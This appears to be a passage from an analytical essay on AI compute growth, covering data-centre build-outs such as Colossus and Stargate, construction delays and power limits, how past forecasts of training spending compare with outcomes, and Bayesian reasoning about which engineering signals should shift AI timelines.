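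xAI used a former Electrolux factory instead of putting up a building, and it didn't wait for a full grid connection. In July 2024, the local utility had an 8-megawatt substation next to the site and planned another for 150 megawatts. The site was receiving 150 megawatts from the grid by May 2025, months after it opened, with another 150 expected that autumn. Gas turbines supplied much of the rest. Aerial photographs from April 2025 showed 35 turbines, according to the Federation of American Scientists, though xAI had been offered permits for only 15.

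The company did something similar at Colossus 2, which opened in January 2026. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, announced the grid connection only around the end of November. Skidmore (2026), in *Tennessee Valley Authority Connects SpaceX’s 1.2GW Colossus 2 Data Center*, describes the legal dispute between those dates. In February, environmental and civil rights groups gave notice that they would sue over 27 turbines that they said had no permits. Mississippi later gave the company a permit for 41 turbines with 1.2 gigawatts of capacity. Campaigners appealed and filed a federal lawsuit, but in November regulators said they would uphold the permit.

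On-site gas therefore saved about ten months at Colossus 2. Other companies can do the same if they can get turbines and will accept the legal risk. The first Colossus needed only about 300 megawatts and used an empty factory, which not every company can find, so the 17 months for Colossus 2 seem a better guide to how fast an exceptionally quick company can build a gigawatt site.

### The Stargate sites

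Stargate is a $500 billion project by OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investment company SoftBank. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) describes seven American sites that should together exceed 9 gigawatts by 2029. The table gives total power and any later news.

| Site | Planned | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 GW | Nearly all capacity running in November 2026 |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 GW | Roof going on the first of ten buildings in April; gas plant approved in November |
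| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 GW | Under construction in September; completion projected for late 2028 |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 GW | First building had a steel frame and some roofing in March |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 GW | Foundation work in April |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 GW | Foundation work in April |
| Lordstown, Ohio | under 0.3 GW | Some land cleared by April |

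Abilene grew from about 0.3 gigawatts in April to almost 1.2 in November. Archer reports in *Texas Regulators Clear 2,582-MW Gas Plant to Power Abilene's Massive AI Campus* that the state has authorised up to 2,582 megawatts of gas power for the Shackelford County campus. The approval came late, given that the developer had promised the first building for the end of 2026. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects that the New Mexico site will have the computing power of 5.1 million H100s, almost five times that of Colossus 2.

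Plans also change. OpenAI dropped a plan to expand Abilene to 2.1 gigawatts, and Microsoft took a 900-megawatt site next door. In August 2026, OpenAI leased a 10-gigawatt campus from SoftBank's energy subsidiary (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). That is more than all seven sites combined, but a lease is weak evidence of when the buildings will be finished.

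Stargate's investors committed to the next increase in investment long before they knew what the last one would earn. Work had begun at six more sites while Abilene was running at a quarter of its planned capacity. Investors may become more cautious as the sums grow, but so far the 2032 version of the projection fits their behaviour better than the 2035 version.

OpenAI's spending gives a rougher test. Epoch AI calculated the 2.2x growth from compute spending of about $6 billion in mid-2024 and $13 billion in mid-2025. At that rate, spending would reach $29 billion in mid-2026, but Epoch AI's later estimate of 3x annual growth implies about $39 billion. So spending growth has probably sped up since the forecast. This doesn't refute the argument, because longer lead times would hardly have slowed growth in the first year.

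OpenAI plans slower growth than that. The internal forecast described earlier puts its compute spending at $665 billion through 2030. If that covers 2026 to 2030, and OpenAI spent $13 billion in 2025, its spending would grow about 1.9x a year. At 2.2x, the five-year total would be $1.2 trillion. The projection with longer lead times averages 1.7x over about the same period, so OpenAI's plan is between the two. Construction could explain the slower growth, but so could doubt about revenue.

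### Late projects and faster builds

In April 2026, the Financial Times reported that about 40% of American data-centre projects due that year would probably be more than three months late. The estimate came from SynMax, a company that analyses satellite images. Hardwareluxx's *Fachkräftemangel und Lieferprobleme* adds that SynMax expected the share to exceed 60% for projects due in 2027.

Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* gives the companies' replies. OpenAI said its build-out was "on schedule" and added, "we will accelerate from here". Oracle said every data centre it was developing for OpenAI was on time, and SB Energy said the same about Milam County.

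That month, SynMax also published *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026), which seems to contradict its warning. The report examined 138 projects due in 2025, which accounted for 82% of the capacity that the United States added that year. The median build time had fallen by five months. Large sites took no longer than small ones, which SynMax attributes to standard designs, prefabricated parts and temporary structures. Meta set the record by installing GPUs in large tents before the permanent buildings were ready.

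Both findings can be true because they cover different projects. The shorter build times apply only to projects that have started construction. Developers had announced nearly 600 projects totaling over 30 gigawatts for 2026, but by April SynMax expected only about 200, totaling 10 gigawatts. A project that waits three years for power and then takes 18 months to build has a short build time but still counts as late by the other measure. Epoch AI's sample is even more selective, since it includes planned sites only if construction has started and they have a good chance of being finished.

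A forecast that adds up announced data centres will be far too high. Fermi America, which had one of the most optimistic plans, raised $746 million from investors in October 2025 to build the world's largest data centre in Amarillo, Texas. It promised a million square feet of space by April 2026. Cleanview's *The World's Largest Planned Data Center Is Running Into Trouble* (2026) reports that satellite images from that month showed no buildings under construction, which put the project at least a year behind schedule. Cleanview also counts more than 70 gigawatt-scale sites that companies have proposed in the United States since 2022.

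The two sides also mean different things by completion. Tom's Hardware gives the second half of 2026 as the delivery date for the whole Shackelford County campus, and by that standard the campus is very late. Epoch AI gives the end of 2026 for the first building and the end of 2028 for the rest. In Epoch AI's dates, "delivery" means handing the building over to the tenant, who still has to install and connect the chips. Oracle may therefore be on time under its contract while OpenAI gets its compute much later than the announcement suggests.

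Even a finished data centre may not be operating yet, as Hardwareluxx reported of one in New Jersey that a developer built for Microsoft. Heffernan mistakenly describes Hyperion as having 1,632 megawatts "live" in October 2026, but Epoch AI projects that capacity for 2028.

Other analysts agree that many projects will be late. Archdesk, a construction software company, cites a Sightline Climate estimate that 30–50% of the 16 gigawatts of data center capacity due in 2026 would be delayed. Only about 5 gigawatts were under construction at the time. In July, *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) again gave a headline figure of up to half.

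Delays don't slow growth if they stay the same length. If planned capacity grows 2.5x a year and every project opens three months late, the world always has about 20% less capacity than planned, but capacity still grows 2.5x a year. If the delay got three months longer every year, growth would fall to about 2.1x. SynMax's increase from 40% to 60% suggests that delays may be getting worse, though its 2027 figure was an early forecast.

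SynMax's totals are more worrying than the share of late projects. SynMax estimates that the US added about 11 gigawatts of capacity in 2025 and expected it to add around 10 in 2026. If that is right, annual additions of power capacity stopped growing while capital spending roughly doubled. More efficient chips would still raise computing power, but only by about 1.4x a year at the rate implied by Epoch AI's two records. Chip sales have grown much faster than that, so some chips will sit unused until buildings are ready, more of them will go to existing sites or abroad, or SynMax's April estimate was too low.

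### Power, parts and workers

Grid connections cause the longest waits. Building the shell of a data centre takes 18–24 months in most of the United States, while the average wait for power is four years, according to figures from the property company JLL cited in *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (Lovely, 2026). At least three Stargate sites avoid this wait by using on-site gas plants. *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026) similarly reports that developers are turning to technologies they once considered too unwieldy.

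Demand for turbines has led to a shortage. Tom's Hardware reports that companies which ordered them in 2025 can expect delivery between 2028 and 2030. Transformers, which change the voltage between the grid and the site, are also scarce. Recent sites took one to three years, but their builders ordered equipment earlier, so a developer that begins planning a gigawatt site now might wait longer.

Some shortages appear only after the building is ready, and a cheap missing part can then hold up billions of dollars of chips. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) points out that missing network switches or optical parts can keep a cluster from working even when the GPUs have arrived. Makers of memory and hard drives had sold all their 2026 production by April, according to InfoCom's *Οι καθυστερήσεις στα έργα data center απειλούν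 την ανάπτυξη της AI* (2026).

Skilled workers are scarce as well. About 5,000 people were working on the Abilene site in early 2026. Construction executives told the Financial Times that OpenAI's sites lacked electricians and pipe fitters, and InfoCom reports that competition for specialists has raised labour costs by up to 30%. With more money, a site can hire workers away from another, but training new ones still takes time. The six other Stargate sites will need many of the same trades at the same time.

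Chip factories also need trained staff. In *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt conclude that the shortage of skilled people makes it unlikely that new manufacturing capacity alone would bring cumulative compute above 1e36 FLOP by 2034.

That limit of 1e36 FLOP is about 800,000 times what the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 could do in a year at full 8-bit speed (about 1.2e30 FLOP). If the world's stock of chips grew 2.5x a year until 2034, it would have done only about 1e34 FLOP in total by then. The finding therefore rules out some extreme scenarios, but it is little evidence about whether the current trend can continue. Negele and colleagues themselves think a large expansion is plausible.

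### Local opposition and state restrictions

Residents have become better at stopping or delaying projects. Lordstown has banned future data centres, and people in Saline Township are still fighting the one OpenAI plans to use there. The New Mexico site has faced protests and lawsuits. Oracle has promised the state 2 gigawatts of renewable energy to ease the conflict, although the data centre will still run on gas (Darth Sahara, 2026, *Oracle пообещала 2 ГВт возобновляемой энергии для Нью-Мексико*). OpenAI has considered calling its data centres "compute campuses" to make them more popular (Hale, 2026, *OpenAI wants to rebrand data centers as 'compute campuses'*).

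State restrictions could matter more, because a developer can't avoid them by moving to the next town. In April 2026, InfoCom reported that Maine was temporarily halting construction and that more than eleven states were considering similar measures. Maine has none of the large sites described here, so a halt there would barely affect the compute available for training. A halt in Texas would affect it far more, because Epoch AI tracks 14 sites there and the state has three of the seven Stargate sites.

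Texas's governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, has made milder demands. She wants data centres to pay for their own power, use less water and keep infrastructure costs off residents' bills, according to a developer's announcement in BIC Magazine's *Giga Energy approves $1B lease on a 60MW Texas AI data center*. The plans for several Stargate sites already call for them to supply much of their own power and use cooling systems that consume little water. Such conditions would make compute somewhat more expensive, but developers could probably afford them because chips make up most of a data centre's cost.

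## How well forecasters have predicted spending

Older forecasts of training costs can now be compared with what developers spent. Cotra forecast in 2020 that the most expensive run would cost $1 billion in 2025. In the 2022 tournament mentioned earlier, superforecasters expected it to cost about $35 million by the end of 2024. The two forecasts differ by a factor of almost thirty, far more than the one-year difference in dates can explain.

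### What the tournament asked

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI and other possible threats to humanity. According to Hadshar, the participants worked in teams, exchanged written arguments and could change their forecasts until 31 October.

Only about 31 superforecasters answered a question on how much would be spent on compute for the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. Each gave five percentiles for every date, and their typical range for 2024 was $10 million to $70 million.

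*XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* (Hadshar) reports that the experts' median forecast of spending for 2024 was $60 million. At most 19 experts answered, and about a third of them specialised in something other than AI or existential risk in general. The experts' initial forecasts were much higher, and discussion during the tournament led them to lower their forecasts, making them less accurate.

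The participants forecast only dollar amounts. Hadshar later worked out the 8.4-year doubling time from the superforecasters' medians for 2024 and 2050. Reversing the calculation shows roughly what they expected for 2050:

**$35 million × 2^(26 ÷ 8.4) ≈ $300 million**

Cotra, in contrast, assumed that spending would double every 2.5 years. At that rate, it would reach the ceiling of 1% of GDP, about $500 billion, by 2050. This is more than a thousand times the superforecasters' figure.

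### Reasons for low and high forecasts

Cotra based her spending forecast on what a large company could afford if it saw a chance of training transformative AI. Most superforecasters instead multiplied the cost of recent projects by a modest factor. The team summaries that Hadshar quotes show why that seemed sensible in 2022. One team wrote that training costs had been stuck at around $10 million for several years. Another pointed out that GPT-3 had cost only $4.6 million, whereas OpenAI's 2018 trend implied a run costing $0.2–1.5 billion by 2021. The same trend would have reached $200 billion by 2023 or 2024, more than the biggest companies' entire budgets.

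Some participants thought spending might fall. They reasoned that Meta and Google were cutting costs, and that cheaper chips and better algorithms could offset the cost of larger models. One team expected a shortage of text to keep GPT-4 from being much larger than Chinchilla, a 2022 model from DeepMind. A few suspected that researchers had been spending to show off and that their employers would soon stop it.

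Forecasters who predicted higher spending expected AI products to earn money and rich companies to compete for the market. They also thought a government might launch a megaproject, perhaps because of rivalry between the United States and China. One participant gave extremely high figures for later years, reasoning that AI could cause explosive economic growth.

The cautious arguments mostly proved wrong. GPT-4 used more than 30 times as much compute as Chinchilla. The cost-cutting didn't last, and capital spending by the five hyperscalers rose by half in 2024. But one team also suggested that total spending on AI could grow a lot while each experiment stayed small. That idea has held up better, since final training runs seem to take only 2–3% of the hyperscalers' capital spending.

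### Scoring the forecasts

Developers haven't published the cost of the largest training run of 2024, so forecasts can only be checked against estimates. The largest run cost at least as much as Llama 3 405B, and probably more. Llama 3 405B used about 4e25 FLOP, which took roughly 27 million H100-hours at 41% utilisation. That much computing cost $38 million for an owner of the chips, or about $57 million at 2024 rental prices. If costs grew 2.4x to 3.5x a year from GPT-4's $40 million, the largest run at the end of 2024 cost $190–380 million.

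The best candidate for 2025 is Grok 4. Its 5e26 FLOP would take about 350 million H100-hours at 40% utilisation. Those hours would cost $490 million for an owner of the chips, or $590 million at the October 2025 rental price. If costs grew 2.4x a year, the figure half a year earlier, at the end of 2024, would be about $300 million, which fits the range above.

The upfront figures are much higher. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that the hardware cost of the leading system has grown 1.9x a year and would reach about $200 billion in 2030 at that rate. Working backwards from 2030 at the same rate gives roughly $8 billion for 2025 and $4 billion for 2024.

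| Forecast | Compared with the cost of the run | Compared with the cost of buying the hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters: $35 million by end of 2024 | 5–11 times too low | about 120 times too low |
| Experts: $60 million by end of 2024 | 3–6 times too low | about 70 times too low |
| Cotra: $1 billion in 2025 | 2–2.5 times too high | 6–7 times too low |

Cotra's figure is in 2020 dollars, so the comparison raises it to about $1.2 billion to allow for inflation.

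Cotra's forecast was closer than the superforecasters' whether spending is measured by the cost of the training run or the cost of the hardware. She expected too much spending by the first measure and too little by the second. The cost of the run is the fairer test, because the tournament asked about a single experiment and Cotra used rental prices. The hardware cost is more relevant to whether money will limit training, because someone had to provide $8 billion before anyone could use the leading cluster.

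Both forecasts also covered undisclosed training runs. If a company did one in 2025 with twice Grok 4's compute, Cotra's forecast was almost exactly right and the superforecasters' forecast was even further off than the table shows.

Cotra's milestones of $20 million for 2020 and $80 million for 2021 were less accurate. The largest known runs of those years seem to have cost $5–10 million, so growth came later than she expected. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) extends the recent trend and projects that single runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027, about two years later than Cotra predicted.

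Industry insiders have also mispredicted spending. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) quotes a 2024 interview in which Dario Amodei put the cost of training Claude 3 at between $30 million and $300 million. He predicted that training a frontier model in 2024 would cost on the order of $1 billion. His prediction was about three to five times too high for a final training run, although he may have meant the whole project or runs that only began that year. Amodei knew far more about costs than any superforecaster, but his error was almost as large as that of the outside experts, and in the opposite direction.

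### Forecasting before ChatGPT

The superforecasters' best defence is that they had to forecast too early. The tournament closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT and more than four months before it released GPT-4. Outsiders didn't know what GPT-4 had cost, and Epoch AI didn't publish its main studies of training costs until 2023 and 2024.

Hadshar notes that the superforecasters' forecast of $35 million for the end of 2024 may already have been too low when the tournament closed, because an early Epoch AI estimate was that OpenAI had spent about $50 million on training GPT-4 by August 2022. The later estimate of $40 million has such a wide margin of error that $35 million could have been about right for 2022. That uncertainty excuses some of the error, but the superforecasters also allowed for hardly any growth between 2022 and the end of 2024.

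Cotra had even less information in 2020, and some signs of growth were public well before the tournament. Microsoft announced a $1 billion investment in OpenAI in 2019. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* gives training costs of $50,000 for GPT-2 and $2.1 million for GPT-3, which came out a little over a year later. The cost doubled more than five times between the two models, although GPT-2 was never the most expensive model of its time.

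The early deadline is an even weaker excuse for the 2050 forecast, which implied spending of $300 million. Spending on Grok 4 exceeded that amount 25 years early, in 2025. Even without knowing about GPT-4, forecasters could have seen that spending might double more than three times in 26 years.

Some participants also seem to have done little research. On a related question about chip prices, one team admitted that five of its eight forecasters had used faulty data, and many had relied on an outdated Wikipedia article. As a result, most of them predicted future prices worse than those already available. This mistake was avoidable, so these forecasts are weaker evidence of what careful outsiders could have predicted.

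### What the spending forecasts do to AI timelines

When Hadshar re-ran Cotra's model with the superforecasters' figures, the median date for transformative AI moved from about 2050 to about 2090. The date was about 2065 with the fastest growth the superforecasters considered plausible, and after 2100 with the slowest.

Epoch AI's Direct Approach model, which estimates the compute needed for transformative AI from how models improve with scale, responds similarly. Its median date for transformative AI moves from 2036 to 2065 with the superforecasters' inputs and to 2052 with the experts'. By default, Epoch AI assumed that spending would grow 34–91% a year, while the superforecasters' answers implied 6–11%.

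In the Direct Approach model, the yearly growth of spending matters more than any other input that Hadshar changed, and the starting amount hardly matters. So the error in the $35 million forecast did little harm by itself, and most of the harm came from assuming that spending would barely grow afterwards.

The participants didn't forecast these dates themselves. At the end of the tournament, the median superforecaster gave transformative AI a 3.75% chance by 2070, while Cotra's model gives about 35% when run with the superforecasters' inputs. The tournament defined transformative AI as world GDP growing more than 15% in a year, which many people would consider unlikely even with very capable AI. The superforecasters probably also rejected Cotra's estimates of how much compute transformative AI would take. Her model is very sensitive to those estimates, and no tournament question tested them.

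### Good on spending, bad on algorithms

In 2025, John Crox compared Davidson's takeoff model with Epoch AI's data for 2020–2025 and with newer projections of what AI companies would do. In the Astral Codex Ten post *What Happened With Bio Anchors*, Scott Alexander applied the results to Cotra's forecast and concluded that Cotra and Davidson had been "pretty close" on spending and on compute per dollar, but far too pessimistic about algorithms.

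| Growth per year | Expected by Cotra and Davidson | Crox, using Epoch AI's data |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | about 2.8x | 3.6x |
| Gains from better algorithms | about 1.3x | 3.0x |
| Effective compute | 3.6x | 10.7x |

The 2.8x is calculated from the other two numbers in its column. The annual growth factor of effective compute was about three times what the forecasters had expected. Algorithms account for a factor of 2.3 of that gap and compute for a factor of 1.3. If the gap lasted five years, the forecast would be more than 200 times too low.

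Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on the study of image classifiers described at the start. She lengthened its halving time from 16 months to between 2 and 3.5 years because she expected progress on a broad goal to be harder than on a narrow test. Alexander cites later research in which algorithms improve at very different speeds on different tasks, and faster on hard tasks than on easy ones such as image classification. Cotra had warned readers that she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

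The superforecasters did slightly better here. Their answers implied a halving time of 1.6 years, while growth of 3.0x a year corresponds to less than eight months. Their question covered only image classification, so they may have been closer partly by luck.

Alexander's praise for Cotra's spending forecast seems fair for the level of spending around 2025, but less so for the growth rate. Cotra expected spending to double every six months until 2025 and then about every two years, or 1.3x to 1.4x a year. Measured costs have recently grown 2.4x to 3.5x a year. If that continues, the largest run will soon cost more than she forecast. She could still be right if spending levels off in 2028, as the banks expect.

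Crox's estimate that training compute grows 3.6x a year is well below Epoch AI's published 5x. The difference matters for a long forecast, because five years of growth at 5x gives about five times as much compute as five years at 3.6x. Alexander doesn't discuss the difference, but it may simply reflect different starting years. Costs have grown 2.4x a year since 2016 and 3.5x a year since 2020. If chips improve 1.49x a year, those rates give compute growth of 3.6x and 5.2x a year.

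Longer training runs could also explain the gap, because without them Epoch AI's figure falls from 5x to 3.6x. But this is less likely because Alexander lists run length among the factors included in Crox's figure. Crox may instead have used a lower number because his sources projected slower growth for the next few years. The 3.6x figure is probably safer for the late 2020s, since run lengths can't keep growing for much longer.

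With Epoch AI's numbers, entered by Crox, Davidson's model gave a date of 2030 for artificial general intelligence, 13 years earlier than Davidson's median. With the superforecasters' inputs, Cotra's model gave a date of about 2090 for transformative AI. The models and definitions differ, but much of the 60-year gap comes from a few growth rates that nobody had studied in much depth.

Astral Codex Ten also mentions the researcher Marius Hobbhahn, who thought the model was overconfident because it used single values for inputs such as chip prices and algorithmic progress. He wanted ranges that could change over time. The same criticism applies to spending, since a range for the growth rate would have shown how much the result depended on that rate.

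### What one boom can teach

The tournament had 172 questions, and the answers to 38 are now known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants underestimated AI in general. Superforecasters gave a 9.3% probability to the score that language models reached on a mathematics test, 7.2% to the score on a general knowledge test, and 20.1% to the score on a reading test. They gave a 2.3% probability to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad as early as July 2025.

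The same boom caused all four events. If the events always came together, the superforecasters' numbers could imply a chance as high as 1 in 43 that all four would happen, and missing them would be bad luck rather than proof of incompetence. If the events were independent, the chance would be about 1 in 32,000, and the superforecasters' judgement would look very poor. Training costs rose in the same boom, so the missed spending forecast adds little to this evidence.

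The experts did better on AI, giving the four outcomes an average probability of about 25%, compared with the superforecasters' 10%. Across all the resolved questions, however, the superforecasters were about as accurate as experts forecasting within their own fields, so neither group's spending forecasts deserve automatic trust.

AI experts and superforecasters also underestimated progress on benchmarks in contests that the researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). Machine learning researchers improved in the second year, but superforecasters continued to guess too low. This suggests that the tournament's timing doesn't fully explain the superforecasters' error in it, though Steinhardt's contests covered much of the same boom.

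The tournament's participants were too optimistic about green technology, so raising all their technology forecasts because of the AI results would have made some of them worse. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but the price was $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and experts expected 0.60 million, but the machines captured about 0.01 million.

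Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumes no change and one that extends the current trend. Even the combined median forecasts didn't beat the trend rule. These results seem to favor extrapolating spending, though forecasters first have to choose a trend. The table extends one team's mid-2020 figure for GPT-3, $4.6 million, to the end of 2024.

| Rule | Forecast for the end of 2024 |
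|---|---|
| No change | $4.6 million |
| 2.4x a year (published in 2024) | $240 million |
| Doubling every 6 months (later analyses of compute) | $2.4 billion |
| Doubling every 3.6 months (OpenAI's 2018 estimate) | $150 billion |

Only the 2.4x rule gives a figure within the estimated range of $190–380 million, and Cottier and colleagues hadn't yet published it in 2022. The superforecasters were right to reject the OpenAI trend, but they were wrong to replace it with almost no growth instead of a slower trend.

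Cotra's relative success is also only one result, and people still discuss her forecast partly because the boom she expected arrived. If AI had disappointed investors in 2022, the superforecasters might look wise, and her $100 billion training run in 2040 might look absurd. She also got fairly close partly by luck, because she started from too steep a trend and then assumed that growth would slow.

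The next good test will be in 2030, because the forecasts will be much further apart by then. If the superforecasters' $35 million doubled every 8.4 years, the largest run would cost $57 million by the end of 2030. On Cotra's path, it would cost $4–6 billion. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* projects that the leading system will have $200 billion of hardware, plus about $90 billion for the building. At the ratios from the 100-day example, a training run on that system would cost roughly $20–40 billion.

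## What fast engineering progress should change in a forecast

Forecasters will hear a lot of engineering news before their 2030 forecasts can be checked, such as a gigawatt site opening early or a training job running for months with few stops. News should change a forecast only if it was more likely under one hypothesis than under another. One hypothesis is that engineers can build the capacity and make it work once someone pays for it, so training compute can keep growing 5x a year. The other is that engineering slows growth however much anyone spends, because factories, power connections and skilled crews can't expand that fast. Training compute would then grow about 2.5x a year, about as fast as chip sales.

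### What one finished site is worth

In an invented example, a forecaster gives the two hypotheses even odds, then learns that a company has finished a gigawatt site within two years. She thinks this had a probability of 0.8 if engineering follows money and 0.4 if engineering slows growth. By Bayes' rule, she multiplies her old odds by the ratio of the two probabilities:

**1 to 1 × (0.8 ÷ 0.4) = 2 to 1**

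Her probability that engineering follows money rises from 50% to 67%. If she had thought the probabilities were 0.8 and 0.7, the same site would have raised it only to 53%, or odds of 8 to 7. The real ratio may well be that small. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt site takes 2.1 years to build, so a two-year finish is not very surprising under either hypothesis.

With the original numbers, a late site would be stronger evidence than a punctual one. Lateness has a probability of 0.2 under the first hypothesis and 0.6 under the second, so the odds would become 1 to 3. A forecaster who counts punctual sites as evidence but dismisses late ones as ordinary construction trouble will end up believing that engineering follows money even if it doesn't.

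### Why five sites aren't five observations

The five gigawatt sites due in 2026 don't succeed or fail independently under either hypothesis. Their owners buy turbines and transformers from the same few manufacturers and compete for the same electricians. Epoch AI also notes that AI developers may have to share the output of the chipmaker TSMC. So even if all five sites had opened on time, it would be wrong to double the odds five times and get 32 to 1.

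Suppose each site has a 95% chance of being on time when supplies are good and a 20% chance when they are bad. Supplies have an 80% chance of being good if engineering follows money and a 27% chance if engineering slows growth. Each site's overall chances of being on time are the same as before, 80% and 40%. But the chance that all five are on time is 62% under the first hypothesis and 21% under the second, so the odds are only about 3 to 1. Even a hundred on-time sites would give about 3 to 1, because the first few already show that supplies were good.

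Three of the five sites had actually reached a gigawatt by November 2026. If the invented probabilities applied to that deadline, this record would give odds of 8 to 9 for independent sites and about 2 to 3 for sites with shared supplies. The forecaster would end up close to where she started, or slightly more pessimistic.

### From odds to dates

The time that compute takes to grow by a given factor is:

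**Years = ln(total growth) ÷ ln(growth per year)**

A thousandfold increase in training compute takes 4.3 years if compute grows 5x a year and 7.5 years if it grows 2.5x a year. The expected wait is the average of the two, weighted by the probability of each growth rate.

| Odds that engineering follows money | Expected wait | Change from even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 (one late site) | 6.7 years | 0.8 years later |
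| Even | 5.9 years | – |
| 2 to 1 (one punctual site) | 5.4 years | 0.5 years sooner |
| 3 to 1 (five punctual sites, shared supplies) | 5.1 years | 0.8 years sooner |
| 32 to 1 (five punctual sites, if independent) | 4.4 years | 1.5 years sooner |

A punctual site shortens the expected wait by about half a year, and even complete certainty would shorten it by only 1.6 years. In one quarter of 2026, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). That is more than twice the effect of the punctual site, and the shift in Cotra's model, from 2050 to 2090, was far larger.

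Going from even odds to 2 to 1 always moves the expected date by a sixth of the gap between the two scenarios. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, predicts that training compute will grow 3–4 times more slowly after 2027–2029, so that six years' worth of scaling would take 20–25 years. At that pace, a thousandfold increase would take about 15 years, and the same site finishing on time would bring the expected date forward by 1.8 years.

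For a leading developer, a forecast of 2.5x a year may be a little pessimistic. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI expects "low double-digit" gigawatts of capacity in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts by the end of the year, its power capacity would grow 2.5x a year, down from 3x in 2023–2025. Chips also do perhaps 1.4 times as much computing per watt each year, so OpenAI's computing power would grow about 3.5x a year if it carries out this plan.

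### How slower compute would delay AI capabilities

A thousandfold increase in compute matters because of what the resulting models can do. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how a slowdown in compute growth would affect models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of software task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found that time horizons doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

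In the study, compute affects the time horizon in two ways. Developers train larger models with it, and they also use it for experiments that lead to better algorithms. If both uses take a constant share of a developer's research and development compute, then:

**Growth of time horizon = a × (1 + b) × growth of R&D compute**

Here a is the percentage by which the time horizon rises for each 1% increase in effective compute, estimated at about 0.45, and b is the percentage by which algorithms eventually improve for each 1% increase in compute for experiments. Since a and b are constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

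Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's projection of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. With this slowdown, models would be able to do one-month tasks with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. For 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because less of the progress towards them happens before the slowdown.

A test of part of the theory used the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families, each of which has several sizes trained with the same algorithms. Time horizon rose with training compute in a nearly straight line on logarithmic scales, although it flattened slightly at the highest levels of compute. If that flattening is real, the delay for one-week tasks grows from two years to seven. Adding human researchers to the theory changes little, since halving compute growth then slows the time horizon's growth by 45% instead of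 50%.

The dates already look too late. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, says the time horizon now doubles roughly every four months, and that METR measured a horizon of at least 16 hours for Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview. At that rate, a horizon of 16 hours in spring 2026 would reach a working month (167 hours) after 3.4 doublings, in mid-2027. If growth in R&D compute fell from 5x to 2.5x a year, the doubling time would rise from four months to seven under the study's rule. The horizon would then reach a working month about ten months later, in spring 2028.

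That acceleration also weakens the theory, which rests on compute and time horizon both having grown at constant rates. If growth in the time horizon sped up and growth in compute didn't, something other than compute contributed, perhaps new training methods. The study also assumes that AI researchers can't speed up algorithmic progress without more compute. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) allows for such a speedup. In its scenario, research gets ten times faster for the same compute as AI advances from automating coding to outperforming top experts. It assumes that quadrupling research compute only doubles research speed, so a developer with half the compute would do research 29% more slowly.

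A compute slowdown would probably delay AI capabilities, but the length of the delay is very uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* predicts that progress will depend more on algorithms if compute growth slows, but in Whitfill and colleagues' theory, algorithmic progress would slow too.

### Which signals discriminate best

The table ranks possible signals by how much each should change a forecast. The probabilities are illustrative guesses, so the order matters more than the exact numbers.

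| Signal | Probability if engineering follows money | If engineering slows growth | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed capacity grows as fast as spending | 0.7 | 0.2 | 3.5 |
| A job on over 100,000 chips does useful work 90% of the time for months | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2 |
| A developer trains a frontier model across distant sites | 0.6 | 0.35 | 1.7 |
| Build times fall | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| Companies announce more sites | 0.95 | 0.9 | 1.06 |

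Completed capacity comes first because it tests the disagreement directly. If spending doubles but the capacity that opens a few years later doesn't, something other than money is limiting growth. Announcements come last because they are easy to make, and companies would make them whether money or engineering were the limit. Companies might even announce more sites if construction were the bottleneck, to reserve power connections they may never use.

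Sustained utilisation on larger clusters is good evidence about software and operations, particularly if the developer also reports the share of time spent on useful work. Meta's short test on 98,304 GPUs is not enough, because some faults appear only after weeks. High utilisation is also not evidence of whether the next cluster will get power.

A successful training run across distant sites would make the power supply at any single site matter less. IFP, a think tank, expects the largest clusters in 2030 to need close to a million chips and about five gigawatts, probably spread over several data centres. Google and OpenAI have already trained models across data centres, but they haven't said how far apart the sites were. A run across sites hundreds of kilometres apart, with its utilisation reported, would be much more informative. It should still change a forecast less than a long job on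 one large cluster would, since a developer might use distant sites because it couldn't build a large enough cluster in one place.

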